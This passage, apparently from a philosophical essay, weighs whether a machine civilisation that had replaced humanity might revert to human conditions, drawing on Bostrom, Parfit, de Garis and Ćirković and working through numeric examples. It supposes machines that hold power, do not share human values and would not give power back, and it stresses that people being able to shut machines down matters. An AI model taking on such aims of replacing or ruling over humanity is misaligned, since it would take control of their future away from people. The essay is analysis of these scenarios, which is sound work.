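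The example shows that two separate copies cannot both be the original, but a single copy might still preserve something worth caring about. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, even if the survivor is not strictly the same person. Bostrom leaves open whether a person could survive as an upload, but notes that the value of a future full of uploads would depend partly on whether they have conscious experiences.

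Restoring human conditions would not necessarily restore human values either. People have held very different values under human conditions, in slave-owning empires as well as modern democracies. People who grew up in the ruins of a machine civilisation might worship the machines and try to rebuild them. The Terrans would then have their species back, but its members would reject the Terrans' values.

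### Who would choose to return

A voluntary return would depend on whoever was in charge. If the machines cared about what people had valued, their rule would not be a disaster by Bostrom's standard, so no return would be needed to prevent one. Humans would most want a return if the machines did not care, but those machines would have little reason to bring people back or give up power.

Machines might return to biology for their own purposes, such as the energy savings Scharf describes, but those purposes would not require them to recreate humans or respect human interests. The machines' goals might also change over time, though this is less likely if digital institutions can preserve their founders' goals for millions of years, as Finnveden and his co-authors expect.

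Losing biological motives might make machines less hostile, but it could also leave them with no wish for a human way of life. Ćirković could reply that people would still live alongside them, as bacteria live alongside more complex organisms. People could then preserve human ways of life even if the machines never came to want them. But then machines would not have replaced humanity, so there would be no replacement to reverse.

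Collapse could end machine rule without anyone choosing it. Any humans who had survived might then recover control of their future. If no humans had survived, the failure of the machines would leave the Earth with neither humans nor machines, which is extinction in Bostrom's sense.

The collapse of an artilect civilisation would show that it was fragile, but would not settle whether the Cosmists or the Terrans had been right. Suppose the civilisation lasted 10,000 years and then failed because it ran out of an essential metal. A Cosmist could still say that 10,000 years of discovery had been worth it, and a Terran could still say that they had never justified the loss of humanity.

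### Posthumanity without machines

The second step holds only in one direction, because Bostrom's criteria for a posthuman civilisation do not require intelligent machines. People who lived for 600 years thanks to medicine could meet them and still hold today's values. His claim that a posthuman civilisation might revert to human conditions therefore has no bearing on whether human and machine values conflict.

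Long-lived humans could also be much more likely than machines to return to human conditions. People who depended on complicated medicine might lose it in a war, while machines could keep copies of their knowledge in many places. Evidence that posthumans often returned to human conditions would therefore offer little reassurance about machines if most of those who returned had been long-lived humans.

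The conflict can also begin long before civilisation becomes posthuman. Carson and the successionists already disagree, and the war de Garis predicts starts while people are still deciding whether to build artilects. If the Terrans won, the conflict would have caused enormous harm without producing a posthuman civilisation to return from.

### When reversibility would matter

The possibility of return offers more comfort the likelier and sooner a return is. Suppose machines have replaced humanity, and their civilisation has the same prospects as the posthuman one in the earlier worked example, with a 10 in 11 chance of reverting before it goes extinct, after about 9,000 years on average. Suppose also that a return has an even chance of including biological humans, and that those humans have an even chance of holding the values the Terrans wanted to protect. The chance of recovering both biological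 humans and those values would then be about 23%.

Bostrom suggests that a posthuman civilisation might grow more secure. If the machine civilisation did so, and its chances of reverting and of going extinct both fell by a tenth every century, the overall chance of a return to human conditions would drop to about 2%. A return therefore becomes less likely as posthuman life becomes safer.

A return that people could bring about themselves would matter much more. De Garis's Terrans feel forced to strike first because they expect to be powerless once artilects exist. If people could reliably shut the machines down later, the Terrans could wait to see how the machines behaved. The possibility that the machines will collapse or change their minds in 9,000 years does not assure the Terrans that waiting is safe.

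Uncertainty about values is another reason to keep a way back. Ćirković points out that extinction prevents all further choices. A Cosmist who might be wrong about the worth of artilects therefore has a reason to keep humans alive, with their own land, energy and records, so that somebody could still correct the mistake. The artilects would give up almost nothing, since the Earth receives so little of the Sun's output. Terrans who care only about the survival of the species might accept this, but those who think humans should govern their own future would still object to living on a reserve that machines could take away.
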